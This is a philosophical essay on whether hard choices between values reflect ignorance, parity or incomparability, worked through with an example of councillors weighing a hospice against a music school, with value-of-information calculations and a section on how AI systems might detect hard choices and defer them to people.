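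Someone who could survey every use of "better" and work out exactly which relation the word stands for might escape this ignorance. If people had used the word differently, her answer would have changed and she would still have been right, so her belief would be safe. Williamson's explanation depends on differences that native speakers can't discriminate, but she could. The argument shows that her knowledge would require a complete theory of how use determines meaning, which nobody has, but it does not show that such knowledge is impossible.

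Williamson appeals to omniscient speakers to argue for sharp boundaries. In Dorr's simplified version, we ask several of them to say "yes" if and only if a borderline pile is a heap. If they all follow the instruction, either all of them say "yes" or none does. Dorr replies that if it is indeterminate whether the pile is a heap, it is also indeterminate whether a speaker who says "yes" has followed the instruction, so we have no reason to expect co-operative speakers to agree. If he is right, even omniscience would not guarantee the councillors a usable answer.

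*A puzzle about fuzzy boundaries*, from the University of Leeds, shows how hard it is to combine an ideal judge with the claim that borderline cases block knowledge. It seems that if someone is procrastinating, a psychologist in ideal conditions could know it. But in a borderline case, the psychologist cannot know that the person is procrastinating. It follows that the person isn't, so the case was not so unclear after all. To avoid this conclusion, we must either allow that a judge in ideal conditions could find the boundary or accept that ideal conditions don't always bring knowledge.

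It is also unclear how much the councillors should pay a judge who could find it. She would work out which project is better by studying how people talk. If people had talked slightly differently, the councillors would have cared about a slightly different relation, funded the other project and been just as satisfied with their reasons. An epistemicist can answer that the councillors want to fund the better project, whatever explains why the word "better" picks it out. Anyone unconvinced by that answer should doubt that this last piece of ignorance is worth removing, even if it could be removed.

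Williamson's argument is about knowledge, so it leaves ordinary judges more room for inquiry than it may appear to. The value of information depends on whether evidence would change the councillors' credences enough to change their choice, and it can do so without giving them knowledge. If we learn that a borderline bald man has fewer hairs than we thought, we should become more confident that he is bald, though we may still not know it. Similarly, the councillors can become more confident that the school is better by learning that its pupils would keep playing for longer than they had assumed. They learn more about which side of the boundary the school is likely to be on, without learning where the boundary is.

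### Comparability from practical reason

Donald Regan defends complete comparability in "Value, Comparability, and Choice" (1997) without relying on vagueness. According to Dorr and colleagues, he appeals instead to requirements of practical reason, and his conclusion is about "good" in G. E. Moore's sense. Moore took goodness to be a simple property that we cannot define in other terms.

An argument from practical reason is more closely connected with inquiry than an argument from grammar. If the reason for believing in a complete ranking is that people need one to choose rationally, then a ranking they could have no evidence about would not meet that need. It would leave the councillors where incomparability would have left them. Someone who argues this way therefore has some motive to say that we can discover at least part of the ranking. But the councillors' need for a ranking does not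 prove that there is one, still less that they can find it. They could also choose rationally without finding it, by maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

### What the councillors might not know

How much the councillors can learn depends on what they don't know. They know the main figures for both projects, but they may not know how many pupils would give up within a year, or how well nurses could relieve the same patients' pain at home. They can investigate these facts about the options by visiting similar institutions or by asking a nurse and a music teacher, but they can't discover them by deliberating.

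They may also have all the facts but have overlooked some of the reasons those facts provide. Perhaps nobody has considered that a bad death can distress a family for decades, or that if the city builds the school later, children could start lessons in a few years, while people who are dying now cannot wait. Deliberation helps here, and so does advice from someone who disagrees, because that person is likely to have noticed different things.

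After that, the councillors may still not know how much weight to give each value. Dorr and colleagues quote an example from the philosopher Hans Kamp, in which Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at solving mathematical problems. We treat both abilities as signs of cleverness, but we have no rule for weighing them when each person is better at one. Experience might help the councillors choose weights. A councillor who has sat with a dying parent, for example, may realize that they had underestimated what is at stake. But this experience is evidence about the weights only if there are correct weights.

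Someone facing a hard comparison might not know all the facts, all the relevant reasons, how much those reasons weigh, or exactly where a vague boundary lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a borderline case relative if it has a determinate answer that our present means are inadequate to find, and absolute if no attempt can settle it. Missing facts and unexamined reasons produce relative cases, and an unlocatable boundary produces an absolute one. Unknown weights could produce either kind, so much of the dispute about whether to inquire is about them.

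Chang's *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* offers a test for vagueness. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can settle the question by stipulating that he is. But if a teacher cannot say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful, and stipulates that it is Timmy's, the question of how they compare remains open. If the councillors' question would also remain open after a stipulation, then something other than a vague boundary makes it hard, perhaps an undiscovered weight or parity.

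Dorr and colleagues are not persuaded that hard cases feel different from vague ones. They imagine a series of better and better careers that alternate between two fields. For any two neighbouring careers, we are inclined to deny that one is good and the other is not, just as we are inclined to deny that either is better. If all the denials about "good" were true, the best career could be good only if the worst one was too. So at least one of these denials is false, as is typical of vagueness. Yet stipulating which one is false seems no easier than stipulating how two neighbouring careers compare. Chang's test does not clearly separate hard cases from vague ones, so the councillors cannot tell in advance whether inquiry can reduce their uncertainty about weights.

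They can still work out what partial progress would be worth. Suppose that each year the hospice would give 50 people a less painful death and the school would teach 100 children an instrument. Suppose also that making one death less painful matters as much as k children learning an instrument. In units of one child's learning, the school is worth 100 and the hospice 50k, so the school is better if k is below 2. The councillors think k is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4. The two projects therefore have the same expected value, and learning k exactly would be worth 25.

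Now suppose that deliberation could show whether k is below 1, between 1 and 3, or above 3, but that vagueness makes it impossible to locate k more precisely.

| What deliberation shows | Chance | Best choice | Average gain over the hospice |
|---|---|---|---|
| k is below 1 | ¼ | School | 75 |
| k is between 1 and 3 | ½ | Either | 0 |
| k is above 3 | ¼ | Hospice | 0 |

Deliberation is then worth a quarter of 75, or 18.75, which is three-quarters of the value of perfect information. Deliberation cannot provide the other 6.25. If the councillors find that k is between 1 and 3, their remaining uncertainty about it is residual, meaning that no evidence they could obtain would remove it, and they should stop paying people to think about k.

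They might still pay for facts. If they discovered that the school could teach 160 children, the school would be better for every value of k below 3.2, so it wouldn't matter where between 1 and 3 the true value lay. If a boundary can't be located, further inquiry is worthless only if no obtainable fact could move the options far enough away from it.

The calculation also assumes that k exists, which Comparability can't establish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some philosophers call values incommensurable when we can compare them but not on a cardinal scale, which measures how large the differences are. If the hospice and the school are like that, the councillors may have a reason to learn which is better, but they can't calculate how much to pay.

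### When to stop

Like Sophie with her studies, the councillors should continue only while the expected gain from the next step is greater than what they give up to take it. The expected gain is the chance that the step will change their choice, multiplied by how much better they expect the new choice to be if it does.

The councillors will rarely know how reliable the next step is, but they can estimate the chance of a change from past inquiries. Suppose the council spent an extra month on each of 20 disputed grants and changed its vote on three, but later changed back on one. People asked repeatedly where "tall" stops applying will draw the line in different places, so in a borderline case they can keep changing their minds forever without learning anything. The councillors should therefore count only the two changes that lasted, which gives a chance of 10 per cent. If a change typically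 improves the outcome by 4, another month is worth 0.4.

That estimate should fall as the months pass without result. One simple way to lower it is to add each fruitless month to the record, so that after n of them the chance of a result in the next month is 2/(20 + n). If a month of inquiry is justified only when it is worth more than 0.32, the councillors should stop after five, because the sixth would be worth 4 × 2/25 = 0.32. The record is a less reliable guide the more the present question differs from the earlier ones, and councillors who suspect that only a vague boundary remains should expect less from another month than this estimate implies.

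Judging each step of inquiry on its own can make the councillors stop too early. With the larger grant, consulting one adviser who is right 54 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because her recommendation of the school could not change the vote. Consulting two such advisers is worth about 0.15 if their errors are independent. There is about a 25 per cent chance that both will recommend the school. If both do, the councillors' credence that the school is better would be about 58 per cent, its expected choiceworthiness would be about 1.6, and the councillors should switch to it. Before they stop, they should check that no affordable series of steps would be worth its total cost.

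## The view that there is nothing to learn

Every calculation so far has assumed that the school is better than the hospice, worse than it or exactly as good. Ruth Chang thinks none of these is true in some hard comparisons. If the councillors' choice is such a case, the two projects are on a par, and no inquiry will reveal which is better because neither is. She also thinks people can create an answer in such cases, which to an observer may look much like finding one.

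### Knowing all that matters

Chang's main evidence comes from cases such as the choice between coffee and jasmine tea, where the drinker has first-person authority, meaning that their own judgement settles which tastes better to them. *Hard Choices* (2017) extends the point to a patient choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches. The patient may judge that neither would hurt more and that they would not hurt equally. A defender of the ignorance view has to say that the patient's judgement about their own pain is false.

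The defender can reply that someone can seem to know how two options compare without knowing it. Chang accepts that an extra grain of sugar can make a drink sweeter without the drinker noticing. She thinks the comparison of coffee and tea is different because anyone can taste the difference between them. But a drinker can taste that two drinks differ without knowing which is better overall. Chang also reports an objection from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who found when comparing whiskeys that his memory of one faded before he got to the next. She answers with an example of two dresses seen side by side. This removes the problem of memory, but the shopper still has to weigh one dress's merits against the other's.

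In the 2017 article, Chang allows for a margin of error in judgements of taste and tries to work around it. A diner who can't rank apple pie and lemon sorbet adds whipped cream to the pie. If the improvement is too slight to notice, the diner adds more cream and some cinnamon until the pie is definitely better than before. If it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet, Chang concludes that the original pie and the sorbet were not equally tasty. But people can probably compare two pies more precisely than they can compare a pie with a sorbet. Suppose the diner notices any difference in tastiness above 1 unit between pies, but only differences above 10 units between a pie and a sorbet. Cream worth 3 units noticeably improves the pie. Yet the pie could have been 5 units better than the sorbet before the cream and 8 units better after it, without the diner being able to tell either time.

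This reply implies that one dessert can taste considerably better to someone than another even though they have just eaten both and sincerely deny it. It is hard to say what would make that true. Chang's argument is therefore strongest for the desserts. It is weaker for the hospice and the school, because how much a painful death matters does not depend on anyone's opinion.

For choices not covered by first-person authority, Chang appeals to practical certainty, which depends on both how confident people are and how much is at stake. Someone on the way to work who is fairly sure that they turned off the kitchen lights need not go back. Someone who wonders whether they left a baby in a closed car should be much surer before carrying on. Chang argues that people can be practically certain that neither of two options is better and that they are not equal. But the lights are either on or off,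 and going home would reveal which. The person carries on only because checking isn't worth the trouble. In the same way, practical certainty that the projects are on a par could justify the councillors in ending their inquiry without showing that there was nothing to discover.

Chang has another argument that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about a particular pair. She compares a career in philosophy with a series of careers in law, each paying a dollar more than the last. The worst-paid law career is worse than the philosophy career and the best-paid one is better. She finds it very plausible that one extra dollar cannot turn a law career from worse than the philosophy career to better. If so, some law career in the series is neither better nor worse. If it were exactly as good, fifty cents more would make it better than the philosophy career and fifty cents less would make it worse.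 Those two versions are only a dollar apart, so it can't be exactly as good either.

Dorr and colleagues accept that a single cent can separate a good career from one that isn't good, and anyone who agrees with them will reject the premise about the dollar. Chang admits that the argument resembles the argument that a man who loses his hairs one at a time never becomes bald, and she argues separately that hard cases are not borderline cases.

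Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, tries to isolate a choice that knowledge would not make easier. The example is Sartre's student, who must either join the Free French or stay with his mother. Wang finds it intuitive that the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. But the student might know both of these things and still not know how much each outcome matters. Wang rejects the ignorance view without arguing against it.

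Goodman (2021) proposes a stricter test in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, asking whether the choice would still be hard for someone with perfect knowledge of the values as well as the facts. This is the right question, but people will answer it according to the view they already hold. Those who believe in a hidden ranking will say that such a person would know the ranking.

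These arguments make it reasonable to think that some comparisons are cases of parity, most plausibly those about taste, but they do not show that the comparison between the hospice and the school is one. Chang also does not think that parity rules out ignorance. She says that people who face hard choices probably are ignorant of something, and denies only that this ignorance makes the choice hard. The councillors could therefore have plenty to learn about the pupils and the patients, and still find that neither project is better.

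### Creating a reason

Suppose they have learned all of it and the projects are on a par. Chang's account of what they can do next distinguishes given reasons from will-based reasons. As Goodman explains it, given reasons rest on facts outside the agent, such as the fact that a hospice would relieve pain, while will-based reasons exist because of something the agent wills. When the given reasons are on a par, a person can put their will behind a feature of one option and so create a new reason to choose it.

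Chang calls this committing. According to Cheng's (2025) *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang illustrated it in a talk at Oxford with a choice of partner. Someone for whom Tom, Dick and Harry are on a par may commit to Harry, which makes him the best person for them to spend their life with. They may instead drift, intentionally choosing to be with Harry without standing behind the choice, in which case he remains on a par with Tom and Dick.

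If the councillors commit to easing the deaths of the city's residents, the hospice becomes the better project for them, and next year they will have more reason to fund home nursing over a youth orchestra. If they commit to music instead, the school becomes the better project. Neither commitment would be a mistake, whereas on the ignorance view at least one would be, unless the projects were exactly equal. So a commitment isn't evidence of how the projects compared beforehand, and nobody can assess it for reliability.

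It is puzzling how a commitment, which is an act of will, could settle the choice when the comfortable chairs do not. The chairs do some good for grieving families, yet on Chang's view they leave the two projects on a par. In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a workshop draft, Chang (2025) describes a hiring committee that commits to productivity, after which a machine gives productivity just enough extra weight to put one candidate ahead. On this model, a commitment changes how much a consideration counts by as much as the choice requires. That explains how a commitment can settle the matter, but it will not satisfy anyone who doubts that people have such a power.

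The example of Harry is also more convincing than the example of the hospice. A person has some claim to decide what matters most in their own life, but the councillors' choice determines whether other people die in pain, and those people may not accept that a vote can make their pain matter less than music lessons. Chang can answer that commitment can settle a choice only when the given reasons are on a par, so the councillors could not use it to excuse a project that was already worse. But then they have to establish that the projects are on a par before they commit, and they can be wrong about that.

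### Coin flips

If uncertainty and parity call for different responses, people could use that difference to tell them apart in practice. Chang proposes such a difference in *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter on software that makes decisions. She compares uncertainty to a choice between two black boxes, and holds that flipping a coin is always permissible in cases of uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness. She holds that it is never permissible in a hard choice, by which she means a choice between options on a par. She means "intrinsically" permissible, that is, permissible because of how the options relate to each other. There may always be extrinsic grounds for a flip, such as saving time.

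The claim about uncertainty is too strong. With the donor's offer of chairs, the larger hospice has an expected choiceworthiness of 1 and the school has 0. A coin flip is worth 0.5, so the councillors would do better to fund the hospice. Without the chairs the options tie, but a flip may still be unreasonable. If the councillors can pay 3 to learn for certain which project is better, they should, since the answer is worth 5. If the only advice available is right 75 per cent of the time, it is worth 2.5, so they should not pay 3 for it and may as well toss the coin. Under uncertainty, a flip is reasonable only when the options have equal expected choiceworthiness and no further information is worth its cost. The comparison with black boxes therefore holds only if the boxes look alike and opening them costs more than the information is worth.

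Restricting the claim to intrinsic permissibility does not help either. In the councillors' model, one project is better than the other by 10, and that relation does not permit choosing the worse one. Flipping a coin is excusable because finding out which project is better would cost too much, and cost is one of the extrinsic grounds that Chang sets aside. She could instead mean how the options relate in light of the evidence, but then uncertainty permits a coin flip only when the options are equally good in that light.

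The claim that hard choices never permit a flip is also open to dispute. Wang thinks that tossing a coin would be unfitting for Sartre's student but appropriate for someone who can't choose between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. The ignorance view can explain this simply, since the more is at stake, the more it is worth finding out which option is better before flipping a coin. Chang's view does better if the student has thought for months and exhausted every source of advice. Many people would still be uneasy if he flipped a coin, although on the ignorance view he would lose nothing by it. Chang can say that he should settle the matter himself rather than leave it to a coin. She has more trouble explaining why he may drift, since someone who drifts doesn't stand behind the choice either. But someone who drifts, unlike someone who flips a coin, still chooses an option for the reasons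 in its favour.

Chang appears to have changed her mind about uncertainty. In the 2025 draft, she holds that if hard cases were cases of uncertainty, it could always be rational to seek more information, and she reserves the coin flip for vagueness. This contrast is better, but it still needs exceptions for residual uncertainty, where no more information is available, and for information that isn't worth the trouble of getting.

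Chang doesn't repeat the older claim in her 2026 statements. In *Ruth Chang*, an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she distinguishes hard choices from choices made with incomplete information and again rejects flipping a coin between options on a par. The abstract of her August ANU lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and Value Alignment*, also distinguishes hard choices from uncertainty, incompleteness and indeterminacy, but doesn't connect uncertainty with coin flips.

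### Machines that hand the choice back

Chang discusses coin flips because she wants decision-making software to treat hard choices differently from uncertain ones. She argues that such software can currently choose one option, choose the other or pick arbitrarily between them. She would add an output that marks the choice as hard, and the machine would then stop and wait for a person.

Her research group is building small trial versions. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a recruitment system that refers a hard choice between candidates to the hiring committee. The committee decides which values matter most for that choice, and its answer changes how the system ranks later candidates. The group is also making an app that takes people through the values at stake in their own hard choices and asks what they might commit to.

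In some existing designs, a machine that is uncertain about a person's goals tries to learn them by asking questions or observing the person's behaviour. The person's answer is evidence of something that was already true. In Chang's design, the answer is a commitment that makes something newly true. She therefore thinks that a machine could not replace the person by predicting the answer. Cheng reports that Chang holds that if the machine acts on a predicted commitment that nobody has made, its values will diverge from the person's.

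Suppose a program could predict perfectly what the councillors would conclude after another year of careful thought. On the ignorance view, hearing the prediction would be as useful as spending the year thinking, and much quicker. On Chang's view, the councillors would learn what they were going to commit to, but the prediction would give them no reason to commit to it.

If two options are on a par, choosing either would not be a mistake, so it may be unclear why it matters if a machine picks one. When an interviewer for Cherwell asked Chang a similar question, she compared the machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career and spouse. Each decision could be perfectly sensible, but a child who always went along with them would become the person their parents wanted and give up part of their own agency. The comparison works well for decisions about a person's own life, but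 it does less to explain why a hospital should not let a machine choose between two equally defensible schedules.

Goodman draws a more restrictive conclusion from the same theory, that there are choices AI cannot and should not resolve. Machine learning needs an objective function, which turns the results of a decision into a single number, and he argues that no such function can represent a person for whom some options are on a par. His main example is fairness. He thinks some conceptions of fairness are on a par, so people have to commit to one before anyone can build it into a system. He also points out that parity can arise in small choices as well as large ones, and that there is no obvious way to tell in advance where it will. This is as much a problem for his proposal as for Chang's, because people can't keep machines away from hard choices that nobody has recognized.

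### Wang's two problems

Wang calls this the identification problem. Wang describes hard choices as those between "incommensurable" options, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. This covers both parity and incomparability. The problem arises from how machines handle several objectives at once. The simplest method gives each objective a weight and adds up the results. A weighted sum ranks any two options or makes them exactly equal, so a machine that uses one will never identify a choice as hard in Wang's sense.

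The main alternative is Pareto optimization, which rules out an option only if another does better on one objective and no worse on the rest. It would keep both the hospice and the school, but it would also keep a hospice that eased only one death a year, since that hospice would still do more for the dying than the school. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, where each option does better on one objective but the choice is easy. Measures of how undecided a model is don't reliably identify hard choices either, because a model may divide its probability evenly between two options when they are equal or when it is uncertain which is better.

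Wang accepts that large language models can describe a choice as hard and explain why. But Wang thinks they are playing the part of a decision-maker by predicting text, without weighing the options themselves. This is debatable for a system that then books a traveller's flight, since it has made a choice in every sense that matters to the traveller. Still, Wang is right that calling a choice hard doesn't show whether a model has distinguished a hard choice from an uncertain one, though people's choices don't reliably show this either.

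As a possible solution, Wang suggests an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the options with slightly different weights. The machine prefers an option only if all the models rank it first, and treats the choice as hard if they disagree. Wang takes the underlying idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one.

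In the councillors' case, for example, the hospice would make 50 deaths a year less painful and the school would teach 100 children an instrument. The value of teaching one child is 1 in all four models, but the value of making one death less painful differs between them.

| Value of one less painful death | Hospice | School | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | School |
| 1.6 | 80 | 100 | School |
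| 2.4 | 120 | 100 | Hospice |
| 3 | 150 | 100 | Hospice |

The models rank the options differently, so the machine reports a hard choice. Adding chairs to the hospice raises the hospice's figure by 1 in every row but changes none of the rankings, as the small-improvement argument requires. If the school could teach 160 children, all four models would rank it first and the choice would no longer be hard.

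However, a defender of the ignorance view could use the same table. If each row is a hypothesis with a credence of one quarter, the hospice and the school both have an expected value of 100. The chairs then make the hospice the better choice, and without them, learning which row is correct would be worth 17.5. If each row is instead a permissible weighting, no row is the correct one, so there is nothing to learn. Wang draws this distinction explicitly, but the ensemble's output can't settle which case applies. It shows only whether the weightings disagree. The designers decide beforehand which weightings to include and whether disagreement among them represents ignorance. If they left out the last two rows, the ensemble would detect no disagreement and would recommend the school.

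A machine that could identify hard choices would still face what Wang calls the resolution problem. An agent resolves a hard choice, in Wang's sense, when deliberation takes it from having no preference to having one, which involves changing its aims. Sartre's student could do this by becoming someone who put the war first. Wang argues that machines cannot change their objectives in a comparable way, because even systems that modify their own reward models do so under rules people have set. Wang is also unsure that we should want machines to have this ability, since a machine that could revise its aims might adopt ones that conflict with ours and would be harder to understand.

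Chang would avoid this problem by returning the choice to a person. Wang replies that this is often impractical. A self-driving car may face many hard choices in a single journey as it trades off small risks to different people. A driver who had to settle each one would be in more danger than one who drove unaided. Trading, healthcare and military systems often have to act quickly too. People build many of these systems so that they won't have to make the choices themselves. They have also long relied on ordinary computer programs that can't recognize hard choices. Wang therefore thinks that identifying hard choices makes most sense for infrequent, slow decisions.

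Chang concedes part of this in the 2025 draft, where she allows that her design may be too inefficient for some uses and that machines might skip hard cases with little effect on the outcome. She thinks that areas full of hard choices may be unsuitable for AI anyway. That is reasonable for prison sentences, but less helpful for a self-driving car, which may face a hard choice when it is already moving.

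### Inquiry into a conflict of values

Isaac Levi offers a way to reject the hidden ranking without giving up inquiry. In *Hard Choices*, Levi (1986) denies that people always have a single ranking of their values. They often have to act while their values still conflict. A rational act then need only be "admissible", which means roughly that the person's values permit at least one way of evaluating the options that ranks it best.

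The chapter *Value Structures* gives a simple example. Jones owes Smith money and is committed to repaying debts. That commitment ranks paying by cash and paying by cheque each above not paying, but it leaves open how the two compare and does not make them equal. For Levi, a value commitment constrains how a person may evaluate their options, and several constraints together may still permit more than one ranking.

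Conflict arises when commitments that could once be met together no longer can. In *Conflict and Inquiry*, another chapter, Levi follows the philosopher John Dewey in thinking that such a conflict prompts inquiry, which aims to remove the conflict by revising the commitments. The council may have promised, when it had money for both, that no resident would die in avoidable pain and that every child could learn an instrument. Now that it can't afford both, the councillors could ask what the promise about music was meant to achieve, and conclude that teachers who visit ordinary schools would fulfil it. They could then fund the hospice without having discovered how many music lessons it is worth giving up to make one death less painful.

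Levi's view leaves room for ignorance. In *Moral Struggle*, the opening chapter, he calls our knowledge of good and evil fragmentary and compares it with science, which is also incomplete and open to revision. But he denies that a conflict of values must be ignorance of a ranking the person already has. The comparison with science also separates him from Chang. Levi thinks people can revise their values for good or bad reasons, as scientists can their theories. Chang's 2025 draft holds that reasons can't guide a commitment between options that are on a par. So Levi's councillors can ask each other to justify a proposed revision, while Chang's eventually have no further justification to give.

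### What another hour is for

Suppose the councillors have heard every witness and have an hour left before the vote. On the ignorance view, they should use the hour to look for evidence about which project is better, and they can value it as they would any earlier step of their inquiry. They could also ask someone else to spend the hour thinking and tell them the result. If many earlier hours have produced nothing, they should expect little from this one.

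On Chang's view, the councillors might spend part of the hour checking that the reasons really are on a par, which has the usual kind of value. The rest is for deciding what the city will stand for. The formula for the value of information can't measure the value of deciding this, because it assumes the projects' values stay the same while the councillors think, and a commitment changes those values. An adviser can explain what each commitment would involve but can't make one for the councillors. Past failures also matter less, since a council that has hesitated for months could still commit in the next minute.

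Levi's councillors would spend the hour looking for a defensible revision of their values that would end the conflict. If they found none, they could rationally fund any admissible project. Given the same facts, a machine built on Wang's ensemble would report the same disagreement after the hour as before it, unless someone changed its weights.

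## Inquiring without knowing which kind of hard case it is

The councillors could plan their last hour if they knew whether there was anything left to find out. But a comparison in which one project is better, though nobody can yet tell which, may seem just like one in which neither is better. Moon (2018), in *Value Incommensurability and Practical Reason*, argues that people facing a hard comparison are nearly always somewhat unsure which kind it is, and that they ought to be unsure.

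Moon's main reason is that values combine in unpredictable ways. Poor grammar usually makes a novel worse, but it makes *Huckleberry Finn* better. He compares this to drugs, whose joint effect may be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. People who know every fact about two options may therefore not know what those facts add up to. Moon uses this point to answer Chang's example of the appointments committee, whose members could all have missed the same thing. He also doubts that drinkers are the final authority on what tastes better to them. Someone might sip two beers and prefer the first, then finish both and decide that their initial judgment was wrong. Sometimes a person's taste has changed, but Moon thinks people also make mistakes about their own taste.

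It is hard to justify complete certainty that a hard comparison has a hidden answer, or that it doesn't. In one of his examples, a voter is 80 per cent sure that two candidates are comparable. His arguments don't show that every hard comparison has a hidden answer, and he doesn't claim that they do.

### The simple answer

Let q be the councillors' credence that their ignorance is removable, meaning that one project is better by 10 and an inquiry would show which. Their credence that there is nothing to find is then 1 − q. Perfect information was worth 5 when they were sure there was an answer, so it is now worth 5q. If the inquiry costs 1, they should pay for it when q is above 0.2. At q = 0.5, they would gain 1.5 on average after paying.

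They can estimate q indirectly, from experience. The inquiry helps only if it moves them from the hospice to the school, and the probability of that is q/2. The council's record on disputed grants suggests a probability of 10 per cent, which would make q 0.2, the break-even point.

The calculation is sound if "nothing to find" means residual uncertainty. In that case the school is still better or worse by 10, and the inquiry fails to show which. A problem arises if the councillors also have some credence that the projects are incomparable. Moon points out that no numbers can represent incomparability, because a higher number for one project would mean it was better, and equal numbers would mean they were equally good. Parity causes the same problem.

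### An average with a missing term

If the school has no defined value relative to the hospice on one hypothesis, its expected choiceworthiness is undefined too. This is true however unlikely the hypothesis is, since a millionth of an undefined number is also undefined. MacAskill calls this problem infectious incomparability. Most people should have at least a little credence in some view on which important values are incomparable, and almost any choice might involve trading one such value for another. Hardly any two options would then have comparable expected values.

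MacAskill shows that ignoring hypotheses that do not rank the options can lead to circular recommendations. The philosopher Jacob Ross relied on a principle of this kind, which tells people to choose A over B if some of the theories they take seriously favour A and none favours B. Suppose there are three policies and three theories, and each theory ranks only one pair of policies and treats the other pairs as incomparable. The first theory ranks A above B, the second B above C, and the third C above A. No theory reverses any of these rankings, so the principle recommends A over B, B over C and C over A. The principle wrongly treats a missing ranking as a tie. A sound version would require A and B to be equally good according to every theory that doesn't favour A.

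Another response is to fill in the missing values. A "completion" of a theory assigns every option a number that fits the rankings the theory does make. One option then counts as more appropriate than another if it has the higher expected value on every completion. MacAskill and colleagues think this works when incomparability is mild, meaning that a large enough gain in one value can outweigh a loss in another. For example, a career as an outstanding clarinettist may be better than one as a mediocre philosopher, even if excellent careers in the two fields are incomparable.

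The method fails when incomparability is radical and no such trade-offs are possible. Suppose someone is 99.99 per cent sure of utilitarianism and has 0.01 per cent credence in a view on which one person's wellbeing can never be compared with another's. They can save a hundred lives or spare a different person a headache. One completion of the second view makes sparing the headache a trillion times as valuable as saving the lives, so saving the lives is not the best option on every completion. Choosing one completion and keeping to it, as Toby Ord suggested, does not help, because an arbitrary choice would then determine what the person should do.

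MacAskill and colleagues reply that a theory with so much incomparability probably doesn't share a unit with other theories. They therefore rescale the theories to have the same variance, a measure of how widely the values of the options are spread around their average. After rescaling, even the least favourable completion opposes saving the lives only about as strongly as utilitarianism supports saving them, and at a credence of 0.01 per cent it is easily outweighed. But if the person's credence in the radical view were above one half, that completion would win. The method would therefore give little help to councillors who think their case probably has no answer.

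The rescaling also discards information that the councillors have. Christian Tarsney objected that a theory on which only pleasure matters and a theory on which pleasure and beauty both matter, but are incomparable, seem to give pleasure the same value. It would be strange to treat the two theories as having no common unit. Likewise, the councillors' hypotheses all give the chairs the same value. MacAskill and colleagues are not wholly convinced by the objection, and suggest that it might be possible to rescale the separate values within a theory instead.

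In his thesis, MacAskill had instead proposed changing the order of the steps. People should first ask what it would be rational to do if each theory, including its gaps, were true, and only then weigh the answers by their credences. If the hospice and the school are incomparable, it would be rational to fund either, so this hypothesis favours neither and the choice depends on the others. The drawback is that judgments about what is appropriate can still form a cycle across separate choices, though not within a single one. He thinks that people who are permissive about incomparability have already accepted this. However, the councillors can know that either project is permissible without knowing how much it matters if they pay for an inquiry that finds nothing.

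MacAskill and colleagues' 2020 book does not settle the question, and they don't claim to have completely solved the problem. They discuss incomplete rankings only briefly. They mention theories that measure some differences in value and leave others undefined, which is the kind the councillors need, but they don't develop a rule for such theories. They call the situations they have not studied "a ripe area for further work".

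### Comparing plans with the same default

No established theorem fills this gap, but the councillors can partly get around it, because they can decide whether to inquire without comparing the hospice and the school on every hypothesis. Suppose they can either fund the hospice now, or inquire first and then fund the hospice unless the inquiry favours the school. To pay for the inquiry, they would forgo new chairs in a care home that the city already runs, which is a loss of 1 on every hypothesis. Suppose also that the inquiry reports nothing if there is nothing to find.

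| Hypothesis | Credence | Result of funding now | Result of inquiring | Gain from inquiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The school is better, and inquiry would show it | q/2 | Hospice | School, at a cost of 1 | 9 |
| The hospice is better, and inquiry would show it | q/2 | Hospice | Hospice, at a cost of 1 | −1 |
| There is nothing to find | 1 − q | Hospice | Hospice, at a cost of 1 | −1 |

The average gain is 9q/2 − q/2 − (1 − q), or 5q − 1, which matches the simple answer. In the last row, both plans end with the hospice and differ only by the cost, so it doesn't matter that the school has no value relative to the hospice.

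This method averages the difference between two plans across the hypotheses. It applies only if every hypothesis gives a difference, so unlike Ross's principle it never treats a missing ranking as a tie. It also can't rank plans in a circle. For any three plans A, B and C, the gains from moving from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A add up to zero on every hypothesis. Their averages also add up to zero, so they can't all be positive.

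The councillors could equally make the school their default. If they inquire and then fund the school unless the inquiry favours the hospice, their average gain over funding the school now is also 5q − 1. If q is above 0.2, they would do better to inquire first, with whichever project they would have funded today as the default. If q is below 0.2, they should vote now, although they can't use this calculation to decide which project to vote for.

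If the donor offers the hospice its extra chairs, the value of perfect information depends on what the councillors would fund by default. It is worth 4.5q to those who would fund the larger hospice and 5.5q to those who would fund the school. The first group should inquire if q is above about 0.22, and the second if it is above about 0.18, so at q = 0.2 only the second group should inquire. Finding a single best plan for both groups would require comparing the hospice with the school on the hypothesis that the comparison has no answer.

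The method fails if an inquiry can favour one project when neither is better. Suppose that in such cases the inquiry favours the school with probability f. The second plan will then sometimes end with the school in the last row of the table. If the projects are incomparable, the difference between that result and the hospice is undefined, and so is the average, however small f is.

If the incomparability is mild, the councillors can still set limits on the missing number. Suppose that even on the hypothesis that there is no answer, an improvement worth more than 10 to either project would make it the better one. Then no completion can put the school more than 10 above or below the hospice. Inquiring is better than funding the hospice now on every completion if:

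5q − 1 > 10f(1 − q)

If f is 0.2, q must be above about 0.43. If the inquiry must always produce a winner and f is one half, q must be above 0.6. Below these levels, the completions give conflicting results and the calculation gives no answer. If the incomparability is radical, the missing number has no limit, and the repair fails for any f above zero.

We can't conclude that a spurious verdict for the school does no harm just because the school isn't worse than the hospice. The difference in value between them is zero only if they are equally good, and the school can be no worse without being equally good. Counting the difference as zero anyway would require something like MacAskill's change in the order of the steps. The councillors can make spurious verdicts less likely by agreeing beforehand on what would count as evidence for the school and by allowing the inquiry to report no result.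 But the stricter they are, the more often they will miss a real advantage, so the inquiry will be worth less than 5q.

### Choosing by the worst case

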